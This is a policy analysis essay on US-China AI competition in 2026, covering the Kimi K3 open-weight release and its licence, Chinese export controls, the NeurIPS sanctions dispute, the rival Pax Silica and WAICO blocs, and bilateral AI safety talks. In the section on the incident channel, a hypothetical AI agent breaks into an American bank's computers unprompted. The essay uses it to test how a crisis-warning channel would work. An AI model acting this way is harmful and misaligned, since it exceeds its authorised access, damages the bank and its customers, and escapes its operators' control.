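Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026, around the time of Xi's speech in Shanghai, and published the weights on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3*, the technical summary released with the weights. Moonshot conceded in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, two of the best closed American models at the time, but said it beat the other models it had tested. These are the company's own comparisons, but few developers anywhere have released the weights of a model so close to the best.

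Anyone may download K3, change it, build products with it and sell them. Moonshot AI's licence has two main conditions. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". A company that sells direct access to language models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. Companies that use K3 only internally are exempt from both.

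The second condition is new. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out on the day K3 was released that the licence for K2, the previous generation, had only the display rule. He also gave Moonshot credit for calling K3 "open weight" and never "open source". Chen and Gu (2026) were less careful in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, a feature in the state-run Global Times, where they called K3 the world's largest open-source model.

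The $20 million threshold applies to all of a company's revenue, including revenue unrelated to Kimi. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*, a commentary on the release, called the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is already above it. In August, Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* reported that Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 percent of what they earn from K3, and that the talks were at an early stage.

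Some other Chinese developers have moved in the same direction. *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (周, 2026), published on the business site Huxiu, compared their licences. Alibaba restricted its largest new model, Qwen3.8-Max, but released a smaller one under a standard open-source licence. MiniMax banned all commercial use of one model, then relaxed this to a revenue threshold for the next. DeepSeek kept its V4-Pro under the permissive MIT licence and raised its own peak prices by 350 percent.

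These conditions are commercial. They depend on what a company sells and how much it earns, and the terms are the same for American and Chinese cloud providers. They partly support Kendra Schaefer's warning that Chinese companies would want revenue from their best models.

### What is missing, and who can run it?

Moonshot described how it collected K3's training data but did not publish the data, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. In *Kimi K3*, an independent set of research notes, Diogenes counts six engineering repositories that Moonshot published under permissive licences. They include software for spreading the model across many chips and for running the simulated environments used to train it on tasks. Another laboratory could learn a lot from this material but couldn't rebuild K3 from it.

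Running K3 is expensive because of its size. The model uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, or fragment of a word. This saves computation but very little memory, because the next token may need different parameters, so the whole model has to stay loaded. Its files take up 1.56 terabytes. Lambda, an American cloud company, ran K3 on 16 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Hyperstack, another cloud provider, used 32 older H100s, which rent for $64 an hour in total, or about $560,000 for a year of continuous use.

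A large company, a rich university or a government could afford that. Most others will pay a host. Willison found seven companies offering K3 on the day Moonshot released the weights, most charging $3 per million tokens a customer sends and $15 per million the model generates. At those prices, having K3 read 10,000 pages would cost about $20. A health ministry in a poor country could use K3 cheaply but would probably have to send its documents to somebody else's data centre, quite possibly an American one. Although K3 is free to download, both vendors ran it on American chips.

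### How widely do people abroad use Chinese models?

Chinese open-weight models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. It counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models by March 2026, against 723 million for American models. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of the Chinese total. In February 2026, developers based 70 percent of their newly adapted models on Chinese ones.

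Downloads are a rough measure of use, because automated systems fetch the same small model repeatedly and a company that downloads a large model once may serve it to millions of customers. About three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are far smaller than K3. The figures also include downloads from inside China. But other measures also show that Chinese models are widely used. On OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models, Chinese models handled 72.7 percent of the tokens processed by leading open models in January 2026.

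Scientists have made similar choices. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Chinese models made up 60.5 percent of open-weight use in research papers that used a single family of models. Qwen alone made up about half, while OpenAI's open-weight model appeared in less than 1 percent of papers.

This is the best evidence for China's claim to openness. Foreign researchers and companies have built on these models without joining a Chinese group or asking a Chinese official, and they can keep the copies they have regardless of relations between the governments. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China.

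### What does the Chinese government restrict?

China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals used to make strong magnets for disk drives, cooling fans and chipmaking machines. Since April 2025, exporters have needed a licence from the Ministry of Commerce to send seven of these metals and related magnets abroad. Under a separate list, revised in December 2023, China bans exports of technology for extracting and separating rare earths.

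On 9 October 2025 the ministry announced much broader rules, under which foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to ship goods made outside China if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the goods' value. Officials would review applications case by case if the goods were for advanced chips or AI with potential military uses. A month later the ministry suspended the rules until 10 November 2026 as part of a trade truce with the United States. Whether or not it has renewed the suspension, it has already written export controls that cover foreign factories and single out AI.

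China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. They require providers serving the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites people to subvert state power. If a service can influence public opinion, the provider must also pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration can have foreign services blocked if they break the rules. The measures exempt research and internal use that doesn't reach the public.

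In February 2024, a government standards committee added that a provider building on another company's base model should use one already filed with regulators. A Chinese start-up could experiment internally with a foreign model that has not been filed, but would have trouble launching a public chatbot based on it.

Under China's March 2024 rules on data exports, a company needs a government security assessment before it sends abroad "important data" or the personal details of more than a million people. Smaller transfers face lighter requirements or none. The rules can keep a foreign developer from training models in its home country on Chinese customers' records, but they also apply to Chinese companies.

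On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with American limits. In September, the Financial Times reported that the agency had told large Chinese technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip. In November, Reuters reported that state-funded data centres had to use domestic AI chips. Both reports relied on anonymous sources, but they fit what Chinese industry leaders say openly. Zhang Jianzhong, founder of the chip company Moore Threads, told Chen and Gu that AI development should rest on "independence and controllability" in computing power.

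Since January 2021, foreign investors have had to undergo a security review before taking control of a Chinese company in important information technology. In January 2026 the Ministry of Commerce also asserted authority over technology that had left China with its developers. It said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, complied with Chinese rules on exporting technology and investing abroad.

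None of this stopped Moonshot from publishing K3. The government evidently tolerated the release of a leading Chinese model as recently as July, though it could still decide differently about stronger ones.

### What happened at NeurIPS?

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), run by a foundation in California, is one of the main annual meetings for AI research. In 2025 more of its papers came from China than from the United States, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

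The handbook for NeurIPS 2026, published on 23 March, said that the conference's foundation had to obey American sanctions law and could not accept papers from sanctioned institutions. It also linked to a US Treasury search tool that covers more lists than the conference was legally bound to apply, as The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* explains. Until then NeurIPS had turned away only people and organisations on the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list, which is often used against militants and drug traffickers. The tool also covers Chinese technology companies such as Huawei and SenseTime. The restriction would have applied to editing and reviewing papers as well as submitting them.

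Within days, several senior Chinese researchers resigned from conference roles, and the China Computer Federation urged members to disengage unless the rule changed, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's official federation of scientific societies, accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges". It also called science "a commonwealth of humanity", according to Tang's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (2026). Mao would say something similar about AI in November.

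CAST then stopped accepting applications for money to attend NeurIPS. It said it would fund trips to Chinese conferences, or to foreign ones that respected Chinese academics, according to a Reuters report by Baptista. CAST also decided that papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2026 would not count as achievements when it assessed scientists' work.

Some of the critics had no connection with China. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, refused to review papers that year. Anthony Zador, an American neuroscientist, called the original wording of the policy "pointless and self-destructive".

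The organisers gave way on 27 March. They apologised, blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers, and went back to excluding only entities on the SDN list. That let Huawei and SenseTime back in. According to Tang, however, about 873 Chinese entities are on that list, and if this figure is right, NeurIPS still could not take papers from any of them.

In mid-April, three weeks after the apology, CAST was still refusing to count NeurIPS papers. A Chinese scientist who had helped run earlier conferences told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit work because they feared doing so would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. Around the same time, 16 societies affiliated with CAST issued a joint document opposing "academic barriers" and "exclusive 'small circles'", according to the trade publication CoinGeek.

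The break was only partial. Chinese news coverage on 2 December, including NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), celebrated Liu Tieyan as the first invited speaker at NeurIPS from a university or institute in mainland China.

The American rule would have been broader, since it turned researchers away because of where they worked, however harmless their papers, but it lasted only four days. CAST's penalty applied only to Chinese scientists and left them formally free to attend, but it outlasted the rule that had provoked it. By April, the penalty was discouraging the exchange that CAST said it was defending.

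### How does China defend its restrictions?

Chinese officials say their controls are lawful and that some respond to American controls. In October 2025 the Ministry of Commerce said its rare earth rules were not export bans, that it would approve qualifying civilian applications, and that the United States had long overstretched the concept of national security and abused export controls. *Working together for fairness and equality* (Jiang, 2026) similarly says China opposes "arbitrary" technological barriers, which leaves room for barriers that have a reason.

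The timing supports the claim of retaliation in several cases. In December 2024, one day after a new round of American chip controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips, though it later suspended the ban. The April 2025 licences came two days after large American tariffs. A government that objects to export controls can reasonably impose its own to bargain for the removal of another country's, much as a country that favours free trade can answer a tariff with one of its own.

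But retaliation doesn't explain why the rare earth licences apply to buyers everywhere, including those in countries that have never restricted chip exports. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, called the October 2025 rules a grab for power over global supply chains. He had an obvious interest, but a German or Indian manufacturer could have made the same complaint. Retaliation also doesn't explain the rules on chatbots, which extend a system of internet censorship much older than the American chip controls.

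The appeal to law is weaker still, because the American controls also rest on a domestic statute and a security reason. If those are enough to justify China's controls, they justify the American ones too. If not, China needs another reason why its own controls are acceptable. The best one is that China restricts less than the United States, which is true of models.

### Which restrictions resemble what Mao criticised?

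The table compares China's restrictions with Mao's objections to ideological lines and closed groups, the 2023 Initiative's objection to disrupting supply chains, and Guo Jiakun's complaint about "long-arm jurisdiction".

| Chinese restriction | Closest American measure | Resemblance to what China criticises |
|---|---|---|
| Rare earth licences | Chip licences | Strong: a dominant supplier decides who may buy |
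| October 2025 rule on goods made abroad | Controls on foreign-made chipmaking tools | Strong: it reaches companies in other countries |
| CAST's penalty for NeurIPS papers | NeurIPS's withdrawn rule | Strong: politics decides which research counts |
| Pressure against foreign chips | Bans on some Chinese telecoms equipment | Partial: it shuts out sellers and leaves other buyers alone |
| Limits on data transfers | Limits on sending bulk personal data to China | Partial: the Chinese rules do not single out one country |
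| Content and filing rules for chatbots | None of similar scope | Partial: the test is ideological but applies to services, not countries |
| Revenue terms in model licences | Closed models | Weak: the terms are commercial and the weights stay public |

The content rules are the hardest to classify. The requirement to uphold socialist values clearly draws an ideological line, and a foreign company that won't accept it cannot lawfully offer the public a chatbot in China. But Chinese companies face the same requirement, and it doesn't stop anyone in another country from developing AI. Most governments claim some right to decide what companies may publish on their territory, though few use it so broadly.

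China's strongest answer is that it has not organised other governments to keep anyone out. Its controls are national, and on present evidence WAICO does not require members to adopt them. This is a real difference from the San Francisco Declaration, but it matters less to a company waiting for magnets, which loses just as much when one government blocks the shipment as when several do. China also needs partners less, because it refines enough of the world's rare earths to restrict the supply by itself. The United States has to persuade the Netherlands and Japan to withhold chipmaking tools.

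## Must other countries choose a side?

No published rule yet forces a government to choose between the American-led and Chinese-led groups, and Kazakhstan has joined both. But American officials have drafted a letter telling partners that they can't join both, and a leading company in the UAE has already removed Chinese equipment as it moved closer to the United States. In practice, the San Francisco group is closed to China and open to countries that Washington trusts. Its members are too politically varied for ideology to explain who belongs.

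### Who has signed what?

The table shows where the nine partners and four other countries stand.

| Country | San Francisco Declaration | AI Opportunity statement | New Delhi Declaration | WAICO agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | Likely | Yes | No |
| India | Yes | Likely | Yes, as host | No |
| Israel | Yes | Likely | Yes | No |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Qatar | Yes | Yes | Unconfirmed | No |
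| Singapore | Yes | Likely | Yes | No |
| South Korea | Yes | Likely | Yes | No |
| UAE | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Likely | Yes | No |
| Philippines | No | Likely | Yes | No |
| Kazakhstan | No | Yes | Unconfirmed | Yes |
| Brazil | No | Unconfirmed | Yes | Yes |
| Indonesia | No | Unconfirmed | Yes | Yes |

The New Delhi Declaration is a statement of principles from a summit that India hosted in February 2026. The column relies on a partial list of endorsers in Millennium Post's *AI for All*, so the absence of Qatar and Kazakhstan from that list is weak evidence that they didn't endorse the declaration.

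The June column is the least certain. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs confirms that Japan signed, and Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that the two Gulf states did. Other Pax Silica members are marked "Likely" because a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post described the 35 signatories as Pax Silica members and other interested countries.

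The evidence for WAICO membership is firmer. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Kazakhstan and Indonesia among the founders, and Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) adds Brazil. In October, RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, found that Kazakhstan was the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories that also belonged to WAICO.

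The two groups hardly overlap, but at least 11 of these 13 countries endorsed the New Delhi text, as did the United States and China.

### May a country apply to join?

Science and Technology Daily accused the San Francisco signatories of building "an exclusive small circle". That circle has grown, as Pax Silica more than tripled its signatories in eight months. When Pax Silica began, ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* called the choice of partners "a bit haphazard" and the omission of Canada, Taiwan, the European Union and India regrettable. India and the EU have since signed.

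But a group can grow and still choose its members. Bahrain signed the June statement, yet Middle East AI News reported that Pax Silica had not formally admitted the country. After the June summit, ORF America still listed the exclusion of Canada and Mexico among the criticisms of the initiative. Both border the United States and trade heavily with it, so they would be natural members of any supply chain group. Their absence suggests that admission depends partly on a government's relations with Washington at the time.

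But there is no public sign that China has asked to join, and the signatories seem very unlikely to admit it, since most of their trade complaints are about China.

WAICO does better on this test because Chinese officials invite every country, though they don't recognize Taiwan as a country. The New Delhi Declaration was the easiest to join. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days of the summit, according to Eastern Mirror's *The number of countries and international organisations joining the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

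### Does joining one group bar a country from the other?

When Pax Silica began, the State Department said it was "not about isolating others", according to LatestLY. But in August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the June statement. An American official told Reuters that the letter was meant to make clear that "you can't have it both ways". In the draft, officials wrote that a government could not both sign the Pax Silica Declaration and belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones.

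If the department sent this letter and enforced it, Pax Silica would become a much more closed bloc than it is now, because members would have to stay out of a rival organisation as well as protect their own technology.

The draft is undated and doesn't mention China by name. Reuters could not find out when the department meant to send it. bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* (2026) summarises an analysis by Tech Times, which pointed out that the officials had not defined a conflicting commitment, set a deadline or explained what would happen to a country that refused. The draft also concerns membership of organisations, so a country could leave WAICO, satisfy Washington and go on buying Chinese servers.

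Kazakhstan is a test case because it has signed on with both sides. Its AI minister signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington in June. Three weeks later the country signed WAICO's agreement, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told the Shanghai conference that "no country should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence". According to RUSI, Kazakhstan needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules.

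The United States has strong leverage if it wants to make Kazakhstan choose a side. Both of Kazakhstan's national supercomputers run on Nvidia's H200 chips, and the country had to wait for an American export licence to launch the first. It has since signed agreements for a $10 billion data centre project at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining and power-generating city, where the minister plans to run 100,000 Nvidia chips. Refusing licences for those chips would hurt Kazakhstan far more than expelling it from Pax Silica.

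But the United States courted Kazakhstan largely for its critical minerals, and punishing it would put that supply at risk. bne IntelliNews also reports a broader objection from the China analyst Rui Ma, who thought the approach could do Washington more harm than good because partners would start to see supply chains as a means of pressure. In late October, two months after the Reuters report, Kazakhstan was still in both groups.

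WAICO is the more open of the two on paper, since China lets its members cooperate with anyone else. But that is easy to promise while the organisation hasn't started work and has no sensitive technology to protect.

### What does a non-member lose?

Countries outside Pax Silica lose little so far, because the November declaration itself restricts no trade. Members get access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects, according to Reuters, and the State Department has promised them faster shipping through Panama. Governments that signed just the June statement get even less, since they have only "symbolically agreed" to a common purpose.

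Membership does not guarantee access to American technology either. The new American chip rule puts Singapore, which signed in San Francisco, in the same high-risk category as non-signatories Brazil and Indonesia. In June, the month of the second Pax Silica summit, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable access to its newest models for "any foreign national, whether inside the US or outside", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). That wording covered citizens of every partner country. Helberg, asked that week about AI's dangers, said the United States was releasing its best models carefully so that "friends and partners" would not come under attack.

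China loses much more, but that is because of American export controls that predate Pax Silica. Its exclusion from the group adds little to that loss for now. This would change if the working groups agreed on a list of sensitive technologies and ten governments began refusing to sell to the same buyers. A country in neither group could then lose access to components from Japan or South Korea as well as chips from the United States.

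Countries that rely on Chinese technology instead could also lose access. Reuters reported in August that Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to some leading Chinese models.

### Do the signatories divide the world by ideology?

Other countries do not have to choose a side according to their political system. Qatar and the UAE are monarchies without competitive national elections, and one party has governed Singapore since before independence. All three signed alongside democracies such as Japan, Australia and the United Kingdom. The wider Pax Silica group includes Kazakhstan, where no opposition party has come close to power.

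The June statement's language fits this mixture. The signatories refer to their "shared values of entrepreneurship, innovation, and the rule of law" but don't mention democracy or human rights. The first two values are hardly ideological, and Chinese officials would claim all three.

Defence ties explain the membership better, since all nine countries have a formal security relationship with the United States, whatever their political systems. Australia, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom have defence treaties with Washington. It has designated Israel and Qatar major non-NATO allies, India and the UAE major defence partners, and Singapore a major security cooperation partner.

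A Chinese official could answer that sorting countries into friends and rivals is itself ideological, a habit left over from the Cold War, but that definition is very broad and would apply equally to China's own partnership with Russia. Mao would have had a better argument if she had said that the group follows American alliances. Her complaint about closed groups is stronger than her complaint about ideology, which she could have left out with little loss.

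### What do India, Singapore and the UAE gain?

**India** signed the Pax Silica Declaration in February, during its AI summit. Signing gives it a place in a supply chain that the United States is trying to move away from China, while India builds its first large chip factories. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), some commentators saw Pax Silica as a "club" whose insiders could control chokepoints in the chip supply chain. Carnegie thinks the initiative was always more about AI than about chips, and describes it as the front end of an effort to promote American technology. For India, this could mean investment and better access to models and compute, but also more dependence on American suppliers.

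India's official reasons were economic. The government's Economic Survey, which Carnegie cites, repeats the hope expressed in the declaration that growth will flow through every level of the AI supply chain. Avoiding dependence on China is another plausible motive, since the two countries' soldiers fought a deadly border clash in 2020 and India banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps soon afterwards. But India bought more than $110 billion of Chinese goods in the year to March 2025, including many of the components in its electronics, and it still belongs with China to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. During a week of summit meetings in February, India both joined the American group and persuaded China to endorse the New Delhi Declaration.

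**Singapore** has the most to lose from a real split. It makes roughly a tenth of the world's chips, mostly in factories owned by foreign companies, and its port and banks serve both sides. China has been its largest partner in goods trade for more than a decade. Its leaders have said for years that they don't want to choose between the two powers.

Singapore belongs to Pax Silica, though its digital ministry was careful to call the group's first text non-binding. Membership gives Singapore a say when the Americans and others discuss how to track chips and which technologies to restrict. It may also help reassure Washington that chips sent to Singapore stay there, though the new licensing rule suggests that Washington isn't yet convinced. Singapore's national AI programme has also built a language model for South-East Asia on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. No American rule prevents this, and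 nothing in the reported text of the declaration would.

**The UAE** wants a very large number of chips. It is building one of the world's biggest data centre campuses in Abu Dhabi with American companies, and the project depends on American export licences. The UAE sent its leading AI companies, including the state-backed G42, to the June summit. According to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026), the visit reinforced the country's position as "a trusted global partner".

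G42 has gone further than most companies to earn that trust. It removed Huawei equipment as it moved closer to the United States, according to bne IntelliNews. It also proposed a verification system in February as a model for other Pax Silica countries, according to Middle East AI News. The system would let American officials continuously check where advanced chips were, who controlled them and whether their use was authorised. In a list of headlines from July, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that the United States had relaxed its chip curbs on the UAE after the country's support in the Iran conflict.

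The UAE also trades heavily with China and joined BRICS in 2024, and a university in Abu Dhabi worked with G42 to build a reasoning model on Qwen. It seems to have chosen a side in hardware but not elsewhere. It made that choice because the United States controls the supply of the chips it wanted, and did so before anybody drafted a letter about membership. For countries with similar ambitions, the application for a chip licence probably matters more than the declaration.

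### Why does the Philippines matter?

The Philippines belongs to Pax Silica but did not sign the San Francisco pact. It has agreed to host an industrial hub for the initiative, and tens of thousands of people have protested against the plan, according to Focal News' *US and Nine Allies Sign AI Supply-Chain Pact in San Francisco* (2026). The site would cover 3,000 football fields, or about 16 square kilometres if these are American football fields.

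Focal News is a small local outlet in California, so the size of the crowds is uncertain. The protests also don't necessarily mean that Filipinos object to siding with the United States. People who live near a huge building site have reasons to oppose it unrelated to China, and the same article reports that cities around San Francisco Bay are moving to pause data centre construction.

Still, the project shows that a supply chain partnership burdens some people more than others. Ministers sign the agreement and investors may profit, while families nearby give up land, water or quiet. A Chinese-built hub of the same size could provoke the same anger. Governments decide whether to choose a side, and the people affected may not have much say in that decision.

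### How do the G7 and New Delhi summits compare?

In June 2026 the leaders of the G7 met in Évian, France. Its members are the United States, Japan, Germany, France, the United Kingdom, Italy and Canada, and the EU also takes part. China was not invited, although its AI industry is stronger than that of any member except the United States. The G7 is more closed than Pax Silica, which has admitted poorer countries and several that are not democracies.

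The February summit in New Delhi was close to the opposite of a closed bloc. About 118 countries took part, according to Millennium Post. India's IT minister announced that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the declaration by the end of the summit, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Later additions brought the total to 91. All G7 countries endorsed the declaration, as did China, Russia and Iran.

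The principles are close to what Mao Ning said in November. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, a summary on an Indian public information portal, lists the fair sharing of AI's benefits across humanity, stronger international cooperation and respect for national sovereignty. The United States accepted these principles nine months before it signed in San Francisco, so the general idea that AI should benefit everyone isn't really in dispute.

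The two governments could agree to the declaration because it is non-binding and its charter on wider access to AI is voluntary. It gives a developer in Kenya, for example, no way to obtain chips. Fortune (2026) reported that many people had hoped the summit would help middle powers keep AI's benefits from being concentrated in a few American and Chinese companies, and that some left with mixed feelings.

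### Are small groups the better way to govern AI?

A small group can usually act faster than a large one. The 42 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement coordinate export controls on military and dual-use goods. Every member, including Russia, must agree before an item is added to the control lists. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, new proposals often stalled. In 2024 the United States and several partners went outside the arrangement and adopted matching controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking technology.

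Small groups of governments can also share intelligence more safely, whether about smuggled chips or a weakness in a data centre, because each additional member could leak it. And only a few countries make the equipment worth protecting, so an agreement on chipmaking tools between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan is far more effective than the same promise from 80 countries that make none.

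Helberg also objects that some large forums promote "digital sovereignty", in which each country keeps control of its own technology. He believes this could lead to "synchronized mediocrity", according to Startmag. The argument is reasonable where governments copy one another's restrictions, but odd coming from an official whose own group asks its members to control technology more tightly.

The main reply is that small groups leave out most of the people they affect. The ten San Francisco countries have about a quarter of the world's population, or about 8 percent without India. If their governments decide which components are too sensitive to sell, a hospital in Nigeria may pay more or wait longer for a server, even though Nigeria had no part in the decision.

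Exclusion can also backfire by pushing countries toward Chinese models. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, told a panel in June that growing calls for national control of AI would probably lead much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). A government that fears losing access to an American service can download a Chinese model and keep it. New American restrictions make that precaution look more sensible, even to governments that would prefer American services.

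The argument for small groups is strongest when the task is to protect something only the members have, such as a machine design or an intelligence source. It is much weaker for setting technical standards or deciding how hospitals and schools should use AI, because those decisions will affect outsiders too. The San Francisco Declaration covers both kinds of task. Its working group on security has a good reason to be small, but the groups on innovation policy and on adoption across the economy would lose little by admitting Brazil or Indonesia.

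## Do rival groups prevent cooperation on AI safety?

The San Francisco Declaration had no visible effect on the presidents' meeting. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, four days after the signing, and discussed the dangers of AI. During 2026 their governments also agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel to warn each other about serious incidents. They did this while the United States tightened its chip controls and accused Chinese companies of theft. So rivalry has not prevented talks, but the talks have not yet produced a limit on AI that either side could check.

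In Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), neither president mentions the declaration. Xi may have raised it privately, since such accounts leave out much of what leaders say, but he showed no grievance in public. According to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), he met Trump at the airport, which he hadn't done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. The American rule on remote access to chips took effect the day they met, and it gave Xi a much better reason to complain than the non-binding declaration did.

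### Three meetings, two accounts

The table shows the results on AI as each government described them. Most of the detail on the American side came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Nothing in the White House fact sheet; Bessent spoke of a "protocol" | A dialogue on AI between the two governments |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue and a channel for incidents | An AI dialogue and a channel for incidents |
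| Shenzhen, November | "Minimum guardrails", and humans involved in military decisions | Xi's call to coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control |

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) covers aircraft, farm goods and rare earths but not AI. On 19 May, however, Guo Jiakun said that the presidents had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI", according to a transcript from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

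Bessent had already described something narrower, telling the broadcaster CNBC that the protocol was meant particularly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to an AFP report in The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper. This is an easy subject for rivals, because neither government gains if a criminal gang can attack a power grid. AFP cited Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from public release so that hackers could not exploit it.

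Fudan University traces the idea of such a dialogue to Xi's November 2023 summit with President Joe Biden in San Francisco. Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Little more came of it before Trump took office. After the Beijing summit, DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* discussed the "uncertain promise" of the new channels. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, concluded in *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) that strategic competition was unchanged.

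Chinese and US negotiators discussed AI alongside trade just before Xi's state visit in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security. The presidents then agreed to create this incident channel and a dialogue on superintelligence, with the next round of talks by November.

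The two announcements match almost word for word, except in their name for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). But China's list of results, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), still uses the term AI. The disagreement is trivial, but it's a good reason not to rely on one government's account of what both agreed.

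Xi also made an argument during the visit close to the one Mao Ning would make in November. He told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi said afterwards that a fair relationship meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage" (*Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*, Xinhua, 2026). American officials have never accepted that principle for AI, where they openly want to stay ahead.

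### How would the incident channel work?

Neither government has said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other, as *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out in September. By 17 November they still hadn't said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).

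Suppose an AI agent made by a company in Hangzhou breaks into an American bank's computers without being told to. Chinese officials might want to warn Washington quickly, so that nobody mistakes the break-in for an attack by the Chinese state. But they would have to decide whether it counted as an incident, and they might fear that admitting it would bring sanctions on the company. Without rules agreed in advance, they could easily wait too long.

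A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. According to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, the two militaries agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication.

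The dialogue could be more useful than the channel. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear whether the round planned for November took place separately from the presidents' meeting.

### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

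Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI. He also said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). This shared opinion doesn't yet oblige anyone to do anything. It does suggest that Trump's position has shifted somewhat, since in September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

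The military pledge is more specific. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes. He then narrowed this, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

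Those versions differ greatly. A ship's defences may have only seconds to shoot down a missile, and sailors can set them to fire automatically. Bessent's first version would seem to forbid that, while his narrower second version probably wouldn't. The second would also let a general approve an attack and then leave a thousand drones to pick their own targets. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the pledge would work. The pledge would still go well beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons.

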